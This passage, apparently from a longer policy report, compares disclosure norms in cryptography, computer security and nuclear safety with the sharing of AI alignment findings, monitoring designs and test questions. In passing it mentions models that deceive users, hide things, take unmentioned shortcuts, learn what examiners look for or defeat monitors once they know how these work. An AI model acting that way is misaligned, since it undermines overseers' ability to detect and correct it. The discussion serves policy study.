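Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack. A hidden trap may catch the first intruder, but attackers can probe a firewall or a popular program thousands of times with little effort and learn from each attempt. Disclosure helps most when many outsiders use a system, when nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and when nobody has the authority to make them install a repair. Swire's model ranks these factors as high or low without numbers, as *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) pointed out, so it can sort clear cases but not close ones.

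Swire's conditions give a mixed result for AI alignment. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a private warning could reach nearly all of them, which favours restricted sharing. But nobody can order all of them to act on a warning, the way Rickover could order his shipyards, and that favours telling the public.

### Bostrom on openness in AI

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, came close to the asymmetry claim. He observed that secrecy stops outsiders from making a project's AI more effective as well as from making it safer. But he thought developers could probably delude themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because capability gives them more objective feedback. If so, outsiders would correct more errors in the safety work. They might also be keener to work on safety,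 since everyone benefits from it, while a company's own staff have private reasons to improve performance.

This is a better argument for the asymmetry than Kantrowitz's, because it explains why secrecy would protect errors about safety in particular. Bostrom nevertheless saw three reasons why openness could leave AI less safe. Safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway, so a general move to openness would speed up other AI research more. Openness would also make the race closer, and a developer would need a comfortable lead to spend six months adding controls to a finished system, or to use a safe version that ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Open development might also lead companies to build similar systems with the same flaw in their controls.

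The claim that safety work would be open anyway was reasonable in 2017, when the large companies regularly presented their latest research at conferences. It is weaker now that they withhold examples of misbehaviour and details of their monitoring. The argument about races depends on how rivals would behave, and informed people disagree. For example, Kokotajlo no longer shares Bostrom's worry.

Bostrom favoured openness about safety techniques, goals and plans, as long as it did not reveal too much else. He was much more doubtful about sharing algorithms and code once advanced AI is close.

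### Why software norms fit AI poorly

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford, found that people on both sides of the argument over GPT-2's release had borrowed their ideas from computer security. One of the Brown University researchers who recreated the model objected that OpenAI had held it back for months, when people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before disclosing them.

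*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publishing software flaws usually improves security. A company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. These conditions aren't guaranteed in other fields. In 2003 Matt Blaze, who had earlier found the flaw in Clipper, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

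AI misuse often exploits human habits that nobody can patch. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people trust a voice they know. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

They were writing about deliberate misuse of AI and left out systems with unsafe defects. Their argument is therefore strongest against publishing research that shows how to do something dangerous with a model. It is weaker against publishing an account of how training went wrong, since a criminal gains little from knowing that a company accidentally rewarded its model for hiding things.

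### The case for carrying the lessons over

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025), by three computer scientists at New York University, makes the fullest case that AI can learn from computer security. They argue that relying on secrecy creates a false sense of security and leads to worse designs in the long run, though they concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack.

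One example from Hall and colleagues is anonymised data. Companies and public bodies used to remove the names from sensitive records and publish the rest. Some researchers had doubts, but little changed until others identified real people in data from AOL and Netflix. Researchers later developed methods whose privacy risks they could calculate. Hall and colleagues also see AI companies repeating the security industry's early mistakes. Many companies' terms of service forbid the research needed to find flaws, and some researchers have faced demands to redact their findings.

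They also argue that customers will put little pressure on companies to disclose more. Most people can't judge an AI system any better than they can judge a cipher, and they often can't avoid AI systems, for example when an employer or a court uses one. Police forces that bought TEA1 radios were in the same position.

Kokotajlo argues against training advanced AI in secret mostly because he guesses that openness would put far more people to work on alignment. The history of cryptography suggests that extra people help only if they have the skill and a reason to look for flaws. Bugs in OpenSSL lasted for years even though its code was public.

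Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development and that it changes much faster. Hatz replies that a loose comparison can still be useful, since finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. Her review shows how scholars use the comparison, but it is not evidence that their conclusions are right.

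One of the works she covers, by the philosopher Toby Ord, bears on Bostrom's argument about races. Soviet spies got the main ideas out of the Manhattan Project despite its security. Ord concluded that an AI project with the same protection would leak at a similar rate, so its rivals would stay close behind. A developer that relied on secrecy to give it time, and put off safety work until its system was nearly finished, would have very little time for that work. Bostrom's six months could disappear even if everyone kept their research closed.

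### No agreed test

A cryptographer who breaks a cipher can prove it by producing the key. Nobody has a comparable proof that a model is misaligned, and two researchers reading the same transcript may disagree about whether the model cheated or misunderstood. Outside warnings may therefore achieve less than they do in cryptography. The attack on SIKE settled the argument over SIKE's security within weeks, but products kept using Dual EC for years because nobody could show that the NSA had kept the secret number.

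Cryptography differs less from AI alignment than it seems to, since nobody can prove that a practical cipher is safe either. Hall and colleagues note that security engineers have no general standard of "secure enough", so they state which attacks a system should withstand and which it will not. They would like AI developers to be as explicit about what their safety claims leave out. Researchers can also measure particular kinds of misbehaviour, as Google did when it counted the shortcuts its model took without mentioning them.

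Bostrom's reasoning implies that outside checks matter more when there is no clear test, because a company's staff can then more easily believe what suits them. But without a clear test, outsiders will also find it harder to convince anyone.

### No separate key

Kerckhoffs's principle works because a cipher has a small key that users can keep secret and replace easily, but a model has no equivalent part. Hall and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its design, so researchers can't learn enough from an untrained copy. A thorough examination therefore requires access to the trained parameters and the training data. Companies have most reason to protect these, because the parameters are their product and the data may contain private information.

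Publishing a model's parameters helps safety research. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report from a meeting of more than 45 specialists, gives the example of Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google released for studying the internal workings of its open Gemma models. But researchers who study an open model may miss problems that appear only in a stronger one.

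Kerckhoffs's principle still makes sense for the safeguards around a model. A company could publish how its monitoring works and keep secret only which randomly chosen transcripts it will examine closely. The random choice would serve as the key, and the company could change it every day. Monitoring that fails once models or their users learn how it works has the weakness Kerckhoffs warned about.

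### Hard repairs and short lives

Programmers can usually find the faulty line in ordinary software, but a developer who learns that a model deceives its users has to train it further without knowing what else will change. Published defences for AI models have also often failed when other researchers tested them. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI has more in common with biosecurity, where specialists are more cautious about publishing because vulnerabilities are hard to fix. It may also be unclear whom to warn. If a model repeats private records from its training data, the developer, the owner of the data and the people described in it all have a claim to know.

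But the MIFARE cards and the Chernobyl reactors were hard to repair too, and that was a strong reason to have outsiders examine them before anyone depended on them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it within hours, which no transport company could do with 200 million cards. It can't do this with a model whose parameters are public, because people can run the model on their own machines. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that nobody monitors models there.

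The speed of AI development is a more serious difference. The Soviet Union ran RBMK reactors for more than ten years before the Chernobyl accident, so outsiders would have had time to study the design if it had been public. Foreign engineers took about a year to work out the control-rod flaw after they had the Vienna data, and the contest that chose AES took more than three years. AI companies often replace a model within months, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed suggests that outsiders will have even less time.

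Training methods last longer than models, however. Google and Anthropic both accidentally exposed written reasoning to grading, so a lesson from one company's model can help another company avoid the same mistake in its next one. Rapid replacement even helps, because a developer can correct a training mistake in its next model, whereas refitting old reactors takes years.

Hall and colleagues write that computer security also moved too fast at first, and slowed down after hastily built systems failed. They think AI developers could learn the same patience. But the security industry learned it from failures that were damaging and mostly recoverable. An AI company that slows down alone may also lose its customers.

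### Safety findings that help the product

Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots pleasant and useful enough to sell. Many alignment findings could have this effect, because a model that follows instructions reliably is a better product. Hatz describes another way safety work can backfire. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, investment in safety sometimes raised overall risk because it encouraged competitors to release immature systems sooner.

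Mayak's waste figures were similarly entangled with its plutonium output, but not every finding is like that. An account of a grading mistake gives competitors little they could use to build a stronger model, whereas estimates of algorithmic progress could help them a good deal. The overlap is therefore a reason to check each finding before withholding it, but it doesn't justify withholding safety research as a whole. Developers who want to redact also have an incentive to exaggerate the overlap.

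### Models that learn from the tests

A cipher doesn't change when someone publishes an attack on it, but a model trained on public text may learn what its examiners look for. Developers may also train models to score well on a known test. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a related result with Grover, a system that writes fake news. When Grover's makers threw out the articles a detector could recognise, the detector had much more trouble with the rest, unless it could train on many of them.

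Hall and colleagues say they know of no good parallel in computer security for a system that becomes less useful simply because people know how it works. Nuclear power has a partial parallel. Counts of emergency shutdowns may have tempted operators to delay a shutdown that the reactor needed, but the NRC published the counts anyway.

For AI, the sensible response is to publish a test's method and results, keep its questions private, and write new questions regularly. Outsiders then can't repeat the test exactly, so someone independent has to hold the questions. Cryptographers never had to accept this limit on openness.

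### Lessons that hold

The Leningrad and Davis-Besse cases showed that people who run a system need to know how similar systems have failed. This lesson applies almost unchanged to AI, because one company can easily repeat another's training mistake, and the company that made it first usually loses little by describing it. Companies should report small failures as well as disasters, though California's law does not require them to report the small ones.

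Reviewers also need the power to stop work, or a way to reach someone who has it. That lesson comes from how organisations behave, so it doesn't depend on the technology. Ord's advice to begin safety work early doesn't depend on it either, because a project can't be sure how long its secrets will last.

### Lessons that hold in part

Restricted sharing should be easier in AI than it was for reactors in one respect, because there are so few leading companies. But INPO's members mostly sold electricity in their own areas and did not compete much, while AI companies compete for the same customers and so have more reason to withhold a finding that would also improve a product. A private group can also end up protecting its members from their customers, as TETRA's manufacturers did with TEA1. Hatz cites Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, which found that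 sharing the more complex technologies took a great deal of trust because each side risked revealing something sensitive.

Cleared reviewers can see evidence that would be dangerous to publish, and the panels that examined Skipjack and the American warheads show that such reviewers can reach sound conclusions. Their work is harder in AI because they have only weeks to study a model that its developer may soon replace. There is also no agreed test, so they must rely more on judgement, which the public has to take on trust. METR's list of the evidence it could not discuss helps somewhat, because readers at least learn what kind of evidence is missing. A government could also require companies to admit reviewers, so that reviewers would not lose access for an unwelcome report.

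### Lessons that fail

Cryptographers publish a whole design, invite everyone to attack it and wait before relying on it. Developers of advanced AI cannot simply copy this, because publishing everything would give away the product and perhaps some dangerous abilities, and nobody could take the model's parameters back if the attacks succeeded.

The confidence that builds as a system ages doesn't carry over either. People trust AES largely because experts have attacked the same cipher for more than 25 years without breaking it in practice. A model that its developer replaces after a few months never builds up such a record, and its replacement may behave differently. Part of the record could survive if developers kept their training methods stable and published how each model had failed, but competition pushes them to change their methods too.
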